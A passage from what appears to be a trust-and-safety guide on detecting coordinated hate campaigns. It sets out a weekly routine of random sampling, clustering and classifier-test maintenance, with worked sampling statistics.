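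These links also let a platform act without deciding whether each post is hateful. Google regularly removes whole networks, and its *Influence operations bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) lists 110 YouTube channels linked to Chile that posted about Colombia's presidential election. In December 2025, YouTube used its rules on spam and deception to remove channels that the Guardian had flagged for political misinformation. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NGO finds 420 YouTube channels allegedly spreading political misinformation across Europe* (2025), the company says it enforces these rules "regardless of political viewpoint expressed". The same rules would apply to a fake network that praised [group].

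That neutrality also limits the approach, because account signals identify deception and many hostile campaigns are open about who runs them. Media Matters' *Meta has earned over $390,000 on hundreds of ads* examined advertisements that described immigration as an "invasion" over a little more than three months from October 2023. More than 75% of the spending came from Judicial Watch, a conservative legal organisation advertising under its own name. The European politicians who turned against Ukrainian refugees also posted from their own accounts. A resident who believes the anti-Qatar advertisements and repeats the story to neighbours is also posting openly. A platform can remove the network that started the story, but it has to judge the resident's post by its content.

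### A weekly monitoring routine

The routine below combines regular sampling with a faster check after major events. Its numbers are starting values that a team should adjust after replaying old posts.

| Step | When | Amount | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a random sample on subjects the narrative might use | every week | 300 posts | monitoring analyst |
| Cluster recent posts and list those that are growing | every week, and within 48 hours of a major event | all available posts, or at least 50,000 | monitoring analyst |
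| Inspect a cluster or an unfamiliar frame | when a trigger is met | 50 posts, each labelled by two people | policy specialist |
| Add the frame to the test | within a week of finding violations | 100 violations and 100 permitted posts | test owner |

An inspection starts if a cluster has at least 50 posts in a week and has doubled from its average over the previous four weeks. It also starts if three posts in the random sample attack [group] on a ground the test doesn't cover.

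The 48-hour limit is based on how quickly a Russian operation advertised on Meta. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) found that the operation often launched themed advertisements within two days of an event, such as the attack on Moscow's Crocus City Hall in March 2024. A team that clusters posts only once a month could miss an entire burst of advertising.

The size of the random sample determines how rare a frame it can find. If a new frame appears in 1% of posts, the chance of drawing at least one example in 300 is:

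1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

If a frame appears in only one post in a thousand, the chance of finding it in the random sample falls to about 26%. A set of 50,000 posts would contain around 50 examples, so the team needs clustering too. The random sample is still useful because it can reveal stories that the software has put in the wrong cluster.

Suppose the policy specialist finds that 20 of the 50 inspected posts break the rules. The true share in the cluster could plausibly be between 26% and 54%, which is precise enough to plan the next step. If the share is 40%, people would need to label about 250 posts to find 100 violations, and the other 150 would serve as permitted controls. With 100 violations, a measured recall of 55% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The team can then write matched sets to test whether the frame itself causes the misses.

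The test owner should be a named person with a deputy, and shouldn't manage the team that builds the classifier, since that team looks better when the test is easy. The owner decides whether a new frame enters the test and reports its recall and false alarm rate separately from those of older frames. If the results were combined, adding difficult items would lower the average and make an unchanged system seem to be getting worse.

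Some inspections will find hostile posts that the policy permits. The owner should send these to the people who write the rules and keep them out of the miss rate. If the accounts seem coordinated, the platform's investigators also need to see the posts. The frame should stay in the test even after the investigators remove the network, because the campaign may return. The anti-Qatar advertisements were back under new names about six months after Meta took the first ones down.
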